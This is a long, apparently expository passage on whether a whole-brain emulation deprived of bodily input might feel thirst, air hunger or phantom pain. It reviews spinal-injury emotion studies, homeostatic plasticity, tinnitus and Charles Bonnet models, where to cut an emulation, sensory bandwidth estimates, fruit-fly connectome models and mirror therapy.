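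Of the other feelings, thirst is the most like air hunger. Cells deep in the brain respond when the blood becomes too salty, and a copy of the brain would include them. Many people are dehydrated when they die, and an emulation that kept such a donor's salt level would be thirsty from the start. Drinking relieves thirst before the water dilutes the blood, because the mouth, throat and stomach also send signals to the brain. Simulated drinking might therefore help briefly, but lasting relief would require lowering the salt level.

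Hunger depends on brain cells that respond to sugar and to hormones from fat and the gut, and on the vagus nerve, which signals how full the stomach is. Without a stomach or simulated hormone levels, an emulation could be permanently hungry, permanently full or neither, depending on what its modellers had assumed.

The feeling of a full bladder is more like feeling in a limb, because the stretch receptors are in the bladder wall and their signals reach the brain mainly through the spinal cord. No chemical setting in the brain would make an emulation feel that its bladder was full, but it might have a phantom bladder for the same reasons that it might have a phantom hand.

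### Whether losing bodily feedback dulls emotion

An emulation that couldn't feel its heart pound might be less afraid, and so less distressed by air hunger or pain. The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of bodily changes like this one. Walter Cannon objected that animals still behaved emotionally after surgeons had disconnected much of the nervous system that produces these changes.

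People with spinal cord injuries seemed to offer a test. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), Hohmann, who was paraplegic, interviewed 25 men with such injuries about their feelings before and after injury. Eighteen reported less fear and 20 less anger. All five men with neck injuries reported less fear, but none of the five with injuries at the base of the spine did.

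One man with a neck injury dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it, and wasn't afraid even though he knew he could burn to death. He also said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". But 23 of the 25 said they had become more sentimental, and cried or choked up more easily at films and goodbyes.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, found little sign that emotions weakened after spinal cord injury in 37 patients. They scored the bodily side of an emotion, such as trembling hands, separately from the mental side, such as a sense of having no control. Among the 23 who could recall similar frightening events before and after injury, the average mental score rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. People with injuries higher on the spinal cord had fewer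 bodily feelings of fear, but their mental fear was no weaker. When patients rated how five emotions had changed, the average change was toward stronger emotion on 18 of 20 scales.

Bermond and colleagues think Hohmann's method produced his result. Hohmann asked for a particularly notable experience from before the injury and then a comparable one from after it, so the earlier event may have been more intense. He also conducted every interview himself and expected emotion to decrease. The second problem could be serious, since about 20% of Bermond's patients changed their account of their emotions after hearing that most theories give bodily feedback an important role.

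Some of Hohmann's subjects admitted giving false answers to an earlier, able-bodied interviewer. All of Bermond's interviewers were able-bodied, so his subjects may have done the same. Both studies also relied on people's memories of how they had felt years before. Bermond's is still the better test, because it measured the bodily and mental sides of emotion separately and explained what made two events comparable. Hohmann's quotations also fit Bermond's findings fairly well, since a man who is "thinking mad" is still angry.

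Later research hasn't settled the question. Moro, Beccherle and colleagues (2023), in *Massive body-brain disconnection consequent to spinal cord injuries*, found few studies of changes in emotional intensity, and the results of those studies were inconsistent. They list Bermond's study among those that found a reduction, but it found at most a reduction in bodily feelings among people with injuries higher on the spinal cord.

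They also summarise an experiment by Prieto Sánchez, Cobos and colleagues (*Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion*, 2002) in which people with spinal cord injuries looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Their ratings and heart rates changed much as other people's did, but their skin's sweat response did not. Complete injuries may have subtler effects. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses a study in which people with complete injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening or angry scenes.

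*Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, 2006) compared brain scans of seven patients and seven healthy people taken while they looked at angry faces, one of which sometimes came with a painful shock to the arm. When that face appeared, the patients had more activity than the healthy group in some brain areas involved in pain and less in some areas involved in regulating emotion. This is only weak evidence against a general numbing, because each group had just seven people.

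Bermond's patients also described emotional feelings in parts of the body where they should have felt nothing. An emulation might likewise feel a pounding heart when frightened, even though it has no heart. It would be unwise to assume that losing a body would make pain or air hunger easier to bear.

However, these patients still received signals through the vagus nerve. An emulation without a body would lose those signals too, so studies of cord injury can't show how that loss would change its emotions.

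## How a simulated network behaves when its input stops

If operators set an emulation's body signals to zero, neurons in its sensory areas would still receive signals from the rest of the brain and might still fire at random. Over the following hours or days, the loss of input could also make these neurons more sensitive.

### Homeostatic plasticity

Neurons tend to keep their average firing rate near a set level. A neuron that has been too quiet for hours or days becomes more sensitive, and one that has been too active becomes less so, a process called homeostatic plasticity. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) describes two ways this can happen. A quiet neuron can strengthen all its incoming connections by the same factor, or it can change the ion channels in its membrane so that it fires more readily.

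Suppose a neuron in the hand area fires at the rate

r = g(I + n),

where I is input from the body, n is random background activity, or noise, and g is the gain, the factor by which the neuron multiplies both. At first I = 8, n = 2 and g = 1, so r = 10. When the hand's signals stop, I falls to 0 and r falls to 2. If the neuron's target is 10, its gain slowly climbs to 5, because 5 × 2 = 10. The average rate is back to normal, but all the firing is now amplified noise. A random fluctuation that used to change the rate by 1 now changes it by 5.

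| Situation | Body input | Noise | Gain | Firing rate | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 8 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20% |
| Input just lost | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Input lost, gain adjusted | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| Crude body, gain adjusted | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 40% |
| Full input suddenly restored | 8 | 2 | 5 | 50 | 20% |

The last row suggests a risk in running an emulation without a body and adding one later. *Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* points out that the adjustment lags hours behind changes in activity, so neurons may become overexcitable when their input returns. The emulation's first sensation of touch might therefore be overwhelming.

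Living brain tissue also becomes more excitable when it is silenced. *Progressive Circuit Hyperexcitability in Mouse Neocortical Slice Cultures* (2024) used a drug to stop all firing in slices of mouse cortex. After ten days, the electrical resistance of one major type of cell had roughly doubled, so the same current had a larger effect on those cells. Inhibition had also weakened, and both changes were still present three days after the silencing ended. Losing a body, unlike the drug, would not stop every cell from firing.

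### Tinnitus after hearing loss

Tinnitus is a ringing or buzzing with no outside source, and most people with it also have some hearing loss. Roland Schaette and Richard Kempter modelled the auditory nerve and the relay in the brainstem where it ends. Hearing loss reduces the nerve's response to sound, but the nerve still fires at random in silence. In the model, cells in the relay compensate through stronger excitation and weaker inhibition, which restores their average firing rate but also amplifies the random firing. The model reproduces the extra spontaneous firing found in animals with damaged hearing. Schaette and Kempter assume that people hear this firing as tinnitus.

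On this account, phantom sounds shouldn't require ear damage. In *Reversible Induction of Phantom Auditory Sensations through Simulated Unilateral Hearing Loss*, Schaette, Turtle and Munro (2012) asked 18 people with normal hearing to wear an earplug in one ear for a week. Fourteen heard phantom sounds, mostly ringing or humming. Eleven still heard them on the last day and matched them best to high-pitched tones, as the model predicted for a plug that mainly blocks high frequencies. The sounds disappeared after the plug came out, although four people still heard one at the end of that day and one person heard them the next day.

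The volunteers knew they might hear phantom sounds, and the study had no comparison group. The model also predicts extra firing in everyone, so it doesn't explain why four people heard nothing. Slow compensation can't explain why people in a silent room may start hearing sounds within minutes, so a faster process may also be involved. *Deprivation-Induced Plasticity in the Early Central Circuits* (2024), a review of rodent studies, reports that inhibitory cells in the early stages of hearing and smell become less active within the first day of deprivation.

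Other researchers doubt that gain is the cause. *Astrocytes and Tinnitus* (2024) mentions recent studies suggesting that tinnitus is associated with changes in neural noise rather than a simple increase in gain. Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss*, propose that the auditory system increases its own noise. In the worked example, that would raise n from 2 to 10 while g stayed at 1. *A Unified Theory for the Development of Tinnitus Perception and Hyperacusis* (2026) attributes tinnitus to amplified touch and body-position signals that also reach the relay for hearing.

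In Schaette and Kempter's model, the noise comes from the auditory nerve, and in the 2026 model the amplified signals come from the body. An emulation of the brain alone would have neither source, so a higher gain would have nothing to amplify unless the emulated neurons were themselves noisy.

### Visual hallucinations after sight loss

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and see things that aren't there, though they usually know these things aren't real. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (2026) retells the case that gave the syndrome its name, in which Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate, saw men, women, birds and buildings after cataract surgery. According to Reichert and colleagues, about 15% of visually impaired people have complex hallucinations like his, and about 50% have simple ones such as flashes and dots.

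Researchers modelled the syndrome with a deep Boltzmann machine, a layered network of on-off units that learns to generate images like the ones in its training data. They trained one version on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, then gave it only blank pictures, and activity fell in every layer. Each unit's bias, a number that makes it more or less likely to switch on, then rose in proportion to how far the unit's activity was below normal. For a while nothing appeared, but then the upper layers quite suddenly began to represent digits, even though the input was still blank.

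When the researchers blacked out 65% of each picture instead of all of it, the same adjustment restored most of the network's ability to recognise what the picture showed.

A single unchanging picture also produced hallucinations, because the units that represented other pictures were too quiet and became more excitable. A crude-body emulation might therefore still have phantoms if its simulated body sat in a chair for weeks and sent the same few touch signals. Blanking only the top half of the pictures produced hallucinations only in that half, so an emulation with well-simulated hands and no feet might have phantom feet but no phantom hands.

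Slightly increasing the influence of incoming signals made a hallucinating network represent the real picture again. The chemical acetylcholine may increase this influence in the brain, so an emulation that omitted such chemical signals might be more prone to phantoms than the original brain.

The model assumes that the brain perceives partly by generating its own images, a popular theory that hasn't been established. It also doesn't explain why many blind people never hallucinate. *High-Density EEG in a Charles Bonnet Syndrome Patient* says this question still has no satisfactory answer.

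### Sensory deprivation and the loss of an eye

Healthy people can hallucinate too if their surroundings are monotonous enough. According to an article in The Conversation, the psychologist Donald Hebb paid students to lie down around the clock, wearing glasses, helmets and gloves that dulled their senses. Most gave up after two or three days, when they could no longer think coherently and had begun to see and hear things that weren't there. The article concludes that an uploaded mind would need an artificial body to stay sane.

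The timing fits homeostatic plasticity, but the students' thinking also broke down, and the models don't cover that. The students still had some input, so they were more like the network shown one unchanging picture than the one given blank input. The article doesn't mention phantom pain, but a short account could easily leave it out.

Losing an eye is more like an amputation. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* describes a man who lost his left eye in an explosion and then saw shapeless clouds that seemed to come from the empty socket. About 30% of people who have had an eye removed see something with the missing eye, usually simple shapes or colours, and roughly a quarter feel pain in it. The operation cuts the optic nerve, which doesn't carry pain signals, but it also cuts nerves that do, so the pain could come from injured nerves, as it seems to in many amputees. People who go blind but keep their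 eyes also lose visual input, and the typical result is visual hallucinations rather than pain.

### Models of phantom pain

Boström and colleagues' 2014 model simulates the loss of a middle finger. In one version, the lost input lowers the thresholds that signals must pass to reach the cortex. The finger's map survives but is only weakly active, and the researchers take this version to represent an amputee with little or no pain. To simulate severe pain, they add much stronger spontaneous activity to the finger's pain pathway. The neighbouring fingers' areas then shift more, while the missing finger's map persists and becomes more active. The model therefore reproduces the main findings behind both the takeover and the persistence accounts.

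But the model doesn't explain the pain. Ramne (2026), in *Advancing the Understanding of Phantom Limb Pain through Mathematical Models*, points out that it assumes the pain comes from abnormal activity in the nerves that served the finger. In the simulation, though, most of this activity enters above the spinal cord, and nothing in the model produces it. *Mathematical and Computational Models for Pain* (2021) notes that the model also has no mechanism for the experience of pain.

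In *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited*, Ropero Peláez and Taniguchi simulated a circuit that controls which signals pass on as pain. After 50 rounds of normal input, they set the input to zero for 50 rounds, then added faint signals like those from a neuroma. The output cell then sent a pain signal even when no input was arriving, whichever of two stable states the circuit had settled into. Of these models, this one comes closest to an emulation that feels pain without input. However, Ramne notes that the result requires the output cell to have a negative firing threshold, and it isn't clear what that would be in a real neuron. Another limitation is that the circuit represents part of the spinal cord, which an emulation of the brain alone would leave out.

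In one model that Ramne developed with Jon Sensinger, the pain comes from what the brain has learned. Pain in this model is an estimate that combines current signals with expectations from past experience, so expectations matter more when signals from a limb become unreliable. In simulations, a history of persistent pain made pain after nerve loss more likely. Having no informative experience of pain also made it more likely, though this is only a prediction. An emulation would inherit the original person's expectations, so it could feel pain for the same reason, but only if expectations can produce pain without any nerve signal.

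Homeostatic plasticity by itself seems more likely to cause phantom touch than phantom pain, because pain fibres are mostly quiet in a healthy person. If a cell that responds only to damage normally has I = 0 and n = 2, losing the body doesn't change its input, and its gain stays at 1. But some cells in the pain pathways also respond to ordinary touch. These cells would lose much of their usual input, and if they became several times more sensitive, the emulation might feel their noise as pain.

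A simulated network that loses its input might have a seizure instead of producing a phantom. *Sleep and Epilepsy Link by Plasticity* describes experiments in which researchers cut the fibres beneath part of the cortex in cats and studied that area for up to six weeks. The area fell silent for long periods, but its connections also became more effective, and the researchers think this compensation can lead to epilepsy.

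### What an emulation would need to include

If homeostatic plasticity helps cause phantom pain, premise 4 depends on whether the emulation includes that plasticity. Without it, the neuron in the example would stay at a gain of 1 and a rate of 2 for as long as the model ran.

The connections in Reichert and colleagues' network stayed fixed during the blank input. The network hallucinated because of changes in its biases, which set how excitable each neuron is. An emulation with fixed connections might therefore develop phantoms, even if it couldn't form new memories, provided its neurons could still adjust their own excitability. Zanichelli and colleagues rank models by plasticity, from those that are completely static to those that grow and prune connections. Their scale has no separate entry for excitability, so a model's rank wouldn't show whether it could develop phantoms in this way.

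*Homeostatic structural plasticity can account for topology changes following deafferentation* (2014) argues that changes in the strength of existing connections, which take hours, can't explain seizures that begin up to five years after a brain injury. The seizures may start late because neurons need time to grow new connections. If the same is true of pain that appears months after a spinal cord injury, only an emulation that can grow new connections would develop it.

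Current fly-brain models lack this kind of plasticity, but a human emulation without it would be a badly impaired person, unable to form lasting memories. Engineers could try to preserve the emulation's ability to learn and remove only the homeostatic changes. But those changes help keep activity stable while learning alters the connections, so the emulation might become unstable without them.

Even a completely static emulation might still have phantoms, since people with a numbed arm experience them before slow compensation can take effect. It might also inherit pain from the original person.

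The delay also depends on how fast the emulation runs. At a hundred times the speed of a living brain, three days of compensation would take about 43 minutes, so phantoms could develop during a test that seemed short to its operators.

### Whether unusual activity would be pain

Researchers describe the digit network as hallucinating because they can decode its activity into a recognisable digit. Boström and colleagues likewise count activity in certain channels as pain. In a comment for the IASP on their model, the psychologist Martin Diers asks whether people with phantom pain differ from people without it because their system is overactive or because the overactivity causes them pain. The model can't distinguish these possibilities because it defines the overactivity as pain.

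Tinnitus poses a similar problem. *Advances in Pharmacological Approaches to Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* (2026) notes that people born deaf seldom report it. They may lack the activity that causes it, or they may have had it all their lives and never recognised it as a sound. The same could be true of the never-embodied network, which would have no earlier bodily sensations to compare its activity with, whereas a copy of an adult would remember having a hand.

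In an emulation, researchers could at least trace where the activity spread. If it stayed in S1, it would probably not hurt, since stimulating that area rarely causes pain. They should worry more if it reached the circuits that make pain unpleasant, kept interrupting the emulation's thoughts and made it ask for relief, as pain had done in the original person. The digit network's hallucinations show that a network can produce learned patterns when its input stops. They don't show that losing input would hurt, because the digit network has no circuits that make pain unpleasant.

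## Where to cut a brain emulation and what signals to supply

The boundary of an emulation is where the emulated nervous system ends and supplied signals begin. If engineers copy a woman's brain but not her spinal cord, a program has to supply every signal that used to travel up the cord from her feet. Without that program, the emulation receives no signals from her feet.

Where the nervous system is cut determines which possible pain generators the emulation includes and which signals operators have to supply to keep the included part working normally.

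### Five places for the boundary

| Boundary | What the copy includes | Possible pain generators it includes | What operators must supply | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole simulated body | Brain, spinal cord, nerves and body | Nerves, ganglia, dorsal horn, brain | A world with light, sound, air and objects | The donor |
| Nerve roots | Brain and spinal cord | Dorsal horn, brain | Signals for every sensory nerve, blood chemistry | Torn nerve roots, severe Guillain–Barré syndrome |
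| Top of the spinal cord and the cranial nerves | Brain, including the brainstem | Brainstem relay for the face, thalamus, cortex | Signals from the cord and cranial nerves, blood chemistry | Complete break high in the neck |
| Thalamus | Thalamus and cortex | Thalamus, cortex | Signals the brainstem has already processed, and the signals that keep the cortex awake | None close |
| Cortex alone | Cortex | Cortex, if it can generate pain at all | Everything the thalamus and brainstem send it | A surgically disconnected hemisphere |

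A copy with a whole simulated body includes every place where phantom pain might start. That shouldn't matter for a healthy donor, whose nerves are uninjured. But a full copy of the man with the electric zapper would include the cut nerve in his thigh, and perhaps the zaps.

Cutting at the nerve roots avoids copying the body and keeps the spinal cord, which stores some learned movement. Including the cord takes little extra computation, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it has 13.5 million neurons, about one for every 10,000 in the brain. But without a body, the cord may be the worst part to include as far as pain is concerned, because its dorsal horn can probably generate pain when it receives no input. Engineers should probably copy the cord only if they can also supply it with good signals.

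Cutting at the top of the spinal cord leaves the dorsal horn out of the emulation. If operators then supply no signals, the result is the no-input emulation. The face's sensory nerves run directly to relays in the brainstem, which the emulation still includes. These relays do roughly for the face what the dorsal horn does for the rest of the body. If they react to lost input as the dorsal horn does, this emulation might have worse pain in its face than in its feet.

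At this cut, touch signals from the foot are much the same as at the nerve roots, but damage signals have already been processed in the dorsal horn, so operators would need a program to simulate that processing. They could set the program to let very little through, but removing pain and temperature signals entirely might itself cause pain, as cutting the spinothalamic tract seems to.

Cutting at the thalamus removes the brainstem's carbon dioxide sensors and breathing centres, and so probably prevents air hunger. Otherwise it seems a poor choice, because it keeps the thalamus, the part of the brain most likely to generate pain, and removes the brainstem systems that keep the cortex awake.

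### People cut off from almost everything

Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, may be the closest people come to losing all their nerve input at once. In the worst cases it paralyses even the face and eyes and blocks much, but not all, sensation. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini) reports that many patients describe vivid dreams and intense hallucinations before they lose the ability to communicate. Some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while completely paralysed. The few brain-wave recordings from this state look normal for someone awake, or only slightly slow.

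The no-input emulation might therefore be awake too, and might hallucinate. The comparison isn't exact, because these patients kept some sensation and their brains still received blood from a living body. Researchers could usefully ask survivors whether their limbs hurt as they lost feeling, although any pain could have come from the inflamed nerves instead.

An experiment on pigs came closer to the physical cut. Researchers removed the brains up to four hours after death and restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. The brains showed no overall electrical activity, but the fluid pumped through them suppressed neural activity, so the experiment can't show whether an isolated brain would wake up.

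### The cortex alone

Surgeons sometimes create something close to a cortex-only emulation in living tissue. Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, disconnects the diseased cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient goes on talking and acting with the other hemisphere, and the disconnected cortex has no way to report anything.

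*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten children who had this surgery. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and the other three had a large part of one disconnected. The study compared brain-wave recordings made while the children were awake, before the operation and about six months to three years after it. Large slow waves, fewer than two per second, had appeared over the disconnected cortex.

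The researchers also measured how steeply the strength of the activity fell from slow rhythms to fast ones. This slope gets steeper in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics. In the disconnected cortex it became steeper in all ten children, and its average lay between the values for the middle and deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep in 44 healthy children. But the state differed from ordinary sleep in that the waves were smaller and slower, and the cortex produced no sleep spindles, short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

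The connected hemisphere stayed awake despite losing its links to the disconnected cortex. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the disconnected cortex produces slow waves mainly because it no longer receives input from the structures below it. Isolated slabs of animal cortex fall into a similar rhythm if they are large enough.

### Islands of awareness

Whether the disconnected cortex feels anything is a separate question. Bayne and his co-authors use the term "island of awareness" for a conscious system that receives nothing from the body or the world and can't act on either.

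Brain scans have given some support to the idea. According to Colombo and colleagues, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), by Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, scanned two children and used a classifier, which matched the isolated hemisphere to patients in a minimally conscious state. For *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026), Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues scanned 26 people after the operation and could analyse the isolated hemisphere in eight. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. Activity in these regions still rose and fell together in the isolated hemispheres, though the network's usual opposition to other regions was weaker.

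Bauer and colleagues consider this network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that it can survive in coma, under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep, so its presence is weak evidence of consciousness. Their own evidence seems stronger, but it isn't decisive. The disconnected cortex was diseased and already slightly slow before surgery, scalp electrodes can miss local activity, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. People woken from deep sleep also sometimes report dreams.

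Bayne and colleagues suggest testing more directly by stimulating the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex the response is. Complex responses are associated with consciousness, even in people who are dreaming and unresponsive. In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen question whether such measures can identify an island of awareness. Bayne and colleagues accept that a complexity threshold that works in whole adult brains may fail in unusual ones. An emulation would be easier to test than a patient because operators could add the pulse in software, but they would have the same problem interpreting the result.

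If a cortex with no input sleeps, it feels no pain, but it doesn't think either. Engineers who wanted a working mind would have to wake it by replacing the input it normally gets from the rest of the brain. Whether it could then feel pain depends on whether activity below the cortex causes consciousness or is part of it, a distinction that Bayne and colleagues draw. If that activity only causes the cortex to become conscious, an artificial substitute could wake the emulation and expose it to pain. If it is part of what consciousness consists of, a cortex-only emulation would feel nothing, however strongly its operators stimulated it.

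None of this gives a reason to expect that the no-input emulation would sleep, because it keeps its thalamus and brainstem.

### Whether a vat has to be a body

Philosophers have long imagined a brain in a vat, kept alive and stimulated by a computer so that it has ordinary experiences. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) ask what this would require.

Thompson and Cosmelli argue that a brain in a vat would need pumps and filters that respond to its activity from moment to moment, because busy areas of the brain need more blood. The brain must in turn help to regulate them, as it does the heart and lungs. The vat must also supply sensations that fit what the brain is doing, without upsetting the life support. For example, when the brain sends a command to move the eyes, the signals in the optic nerve must change to match. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best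 and probably only way to achieve this is to give the brain real sensory and motor equipment that it controls.

By then the vat regulates itself and moves under the brain's control. They conclude that any adequate vat would be a surrogate body, though not necessarily one made of flesh.

The part about blood applies only weakly to an emulation, because simulated neurons don't die if nobody simulates their oxygen supply, and operators can fix the blood chemistry at healthy values. This is one of the few ways an emulation is easier to look after than a brain. The part about sensation still applies fully, because an emulation that tries to turn its head expects the view to change, whatever hardware it runs on.

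Thompson and Cosmelli also make a stronger claim, that the smallest system capable of consciousness probably includes a body. The philosopher Jesse Prinz uses phantom limb pain to argue the opposite, since people can still feel a limb after losing it. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that this explains only what a person feels, not why the person is conscious at all. Their reply is fair, since an amputee still has the rest of a living body.

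Their positive case is weaker. They compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which might go through the right motions without digesting anything. But digestion by definition requires food, whereas whether experience requires a body is the point in dispute. They also admit that a brain with imperfect bodily signals might have some kind of consciousness. That possibility is worrying for an emulation, because signals too poor for a normal life might still be enough for pain.

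### Sandberg and Bostrom's simulated body

Sandberg and Bostrom would divide the work among three programs. The brain emulator sends out motor commands. A body simulator turns these into muscle contractions or movements, and sends back sensory signals that depend on the state of the body and its surroundings. An environment simulator keeps track of those surroundings and responds when the body acts on them. Another layer of software allocates computing power, makes backups and handles security.

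The body could instead be a robot, or a living body fitted with nerve interfaces, with the emulation running on a computer elsewhere. A robot would suit an emulation only if the emulation ran at about the speed of a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that early emulations may run more slowly. To an emulation running at a tenth of normal speed, a dropped cup would seem to hit the floor in a tenth of the usual time. A virtual body avoids this mismatch because it can run at the same speed as the emulation.

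They expect simulating the body's chemistry to take fairly little computing power. It involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer. They also expect some parts of the body to need more accurate simulation than others, but don't say which.

### Silence, noise, recordings and closed loops

Once engineers have chosen where to cut the emulation, they have to decide what signals to send across the boundary. Sending no signals is the simplest option, but also the most likely to make sensory neurons overexcitable.

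Random noise at each nerve's resting rate would keep the neurons busier, but the rates have to be right for each type of fibre. Pain fibres are nearly silent in a healthy person, so giving every fibre the same average rate could put the emulation in severe pain. Many touch fibres respond only while something is moving across or into the skin, so a realistic signal from a resting hand would include little activity from them.

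Even correct resting rates may be too low, because a living hand doesn't rest all day. If the noise never rose above the resting rate, neurons would still become more sensitive, though less so than with no input. Noise also lacks the pattern of a real touch, which activates neighbouring fibres together. The noise might feel to the emulation like pins and needles, or like nothing in particular.

A recording from a living person would have realistic rates and patterns. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording signals in the nerves and spinal cord to check simulated bodies against, and point out that replaying the same recording allows different versions of an emulation to be compared. But a recording can't respond to what the emulation tries to do. If it comes from someone walking, the emulation will feel its legs walk while it tries to sit down. Researchers disagree about whether such a mismatch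 between intention and feeling can itself hurt.

Storing a separate recording for every possible movement wouldn't work either. A hand has about 27 kinds of movement. If each had only ten possible positions, the hand would have 10²⁷ postures, even without counting what it might touch. Thompson and Cosmelli cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the general point that the possibilities multiply too fast to store.

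They also object to recordings because identical inputs don't guarantee identical brain activity. A tiny difference at the start can grow until the brain is doing something quite different and the recorded sensations no longer match its movements. The one exception is when two copies of an emulation start in exactly the same state and use the same random numbers. Signals recorded from one will then fit the other perfectly, but the second copy would only relive what the first had lived through.

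A closed loop avoids these problems by calculating each sensation from what the emulation has just done. It only has to simulate the hand's current posture, so it doesn't need to store 10²⁷ of them. The hard part is calculating the sensations accurately and promptly.

Different nerves could get different kinds of signal. A recording might be enough for the lungs, if it is of steady breathing, and perhaps for the gut. The limbs and eyes move at will, so they need a feedback loop in which motor commands change the sensory signals. For an emulation with a crude body, a rough loop for the hands and feet plus recordings for the inner organs would probably be more worthwhile than a detailed model of the skin that never responds to movement.

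### How much traffic the nerves carry

Fibre counts give a rough idea of how much data a body has to supply. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) estimates that about 230,000 fibres carry touch from a young adult's skin, with a plausible range of 200,000 to 270,000. Earlier estimates ranged from 45,000 to millions. The palms account for 15% of these fibres and the skin of the face and lips for 19%, so a body simulator with limited capacity should devote about a third of its touch signals to these areas. One palm has around 17,000 fibres, while the sole of a foot has only about 4,000.

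Corniani and Saal put each optic nerve at roughly a million fibres. For the ear, they give about 12,000 hair cells, which are receptors, not nerve fibres. Commonly used round figures are 30,000 fibres for each auditory nerve and 100,000 for each vagus nerve, where perhaps 80,000 carry signals towards the brain. The firing rates below are illustrative assumptions, since real rates vary widely between fibres.

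| Source | Fibres | Assumed impulses per fibre per second at rest | Total impulses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both optic nerves | 2,000,000 | 10 | 20,000,000 |
| Both auditory nerves | 60,000 | 50 | 3,000,000 |
| Touch from the whole skin | 230,000 | 1 | 230,000 |
| Both vagus nerves | 160,000 | 1 | 160,000 |
| Total | 2,450,000 | | 23,390,000 |

A computer could list which fibres fire in each millisecond. Identifying one fibre among 2.45 million takes 22 bits, so the list would come to about 64 megabytes per second, which an ordinary computer can handle. If every fibre fired 100 times a second, the total would be only about ten times larger.

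The table leaves out muscle and joint sense, balance, taste and smell, and the thin fibres for pain, temperature and gentle stroking. Including them would raise the fibre count considerably, but the pain fibres would add few signals at rest.

On these assumptions, vision makes up about 85% of the traffic and touch about 1%. Dropping touch while keeping sight would therefore save almost no bandwidth, and it might give the emulation a phantom hand or foot.

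The right amount of input also depends on the donor's age. Corniani and Saal estimate that people lose 5 to 8% of their touch fibres every decade, so a donor in their seventies would have about a quarter to a third fewer than in their twenties. If the donor's neurons have become more sensitive to compensate, signals modelled on young skin might feel too intense.

### What fruit fly models have shown

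Fruit flies are the best real example of how the boundary matters, because researchers have built fly models with two different boundaries. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues that included the wiring of the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. All the neurons had the same electrical properties. The strength of each connection was the number of contacts between the two cells multiplied by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error.

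Even so, the model reproduced simple behaviour. When the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. But the researchers set the sugar signal themselves, and the model's output could not change the taste signals it received next.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map, made with the research institute HHMI Janelia and others, is the largest brain map so far. It includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body and signals back from it, so modellers can now connect the fly's own wiring to a simulated body. In a human, the equivalent would be moving the cut from the top of the spinal cord to the nerve roots.

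Within days, people online were showing the virtual fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooting game Doom, or steering a robot. Mineault looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had learned a single track and couldn't play others, so although its output reached the game, it made little use of what the fly was supposed to be seeing.

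In other projects, people trained a flexible controller on top of the fly's wiring, or adjusted the wiring itself by training. Good play in those cases mostly reflects the training, so it is weak evidence about the fly. Mineault calls a working loop through an unaltered map an unsolved research problem. The map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell.

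Some onlookers worried that people were torturing the fly. Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Whether or not flies are conscious, these models offer an inexpensive way to study where to cut an emulation. Researchers could run the same wiring with and without the nerve cord, supply no input, noise, a recording or closed-loop feedback, and see which combination keeps activity closest to that of a living fly. To test whether a lack of input produces anything like a phantom, they would first have to add the slow changes in sensitivity that current fly models lack.

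## Mirror therapy, motor imagery and virtual reality

When someone tries to clench a missing hand, they see nothing move. Mirror therapy and the treatments that grew out of it show the patient a limb that seems to make the movement they are attempting. These treatments provide feedback for one limb and only through sight, while an emulation would need feedback for its whole body. If matching feedback relieves phantom pain, that is a reason to give an emulation a body that responds when it tries to move, but if mismatched feedback causes pain, a crude simulated body that responds inaccurately might cause pain too.

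### What the patient does

In mirror therapy, the patient sits with an upright mirror between the legs or arms, so that it hides the stump and reflects the intact limb. The reflection appears where the missing limb would be, and the patient watches it while moving the intact limb and the phantom together. Moseley, Gallace and Spence write in *Is mirror therapy all it is cracked up to be* that people often feel as though they are looking through clear glass, and that an amputee may feel the phantom come to life. The illusion works because sight tends to override the sense of where a limb is. Watching the reflection can also be upsetting, and Miranda Hitti of CBS News reports that two patients in one trial had brief bouts of grief as they did so.

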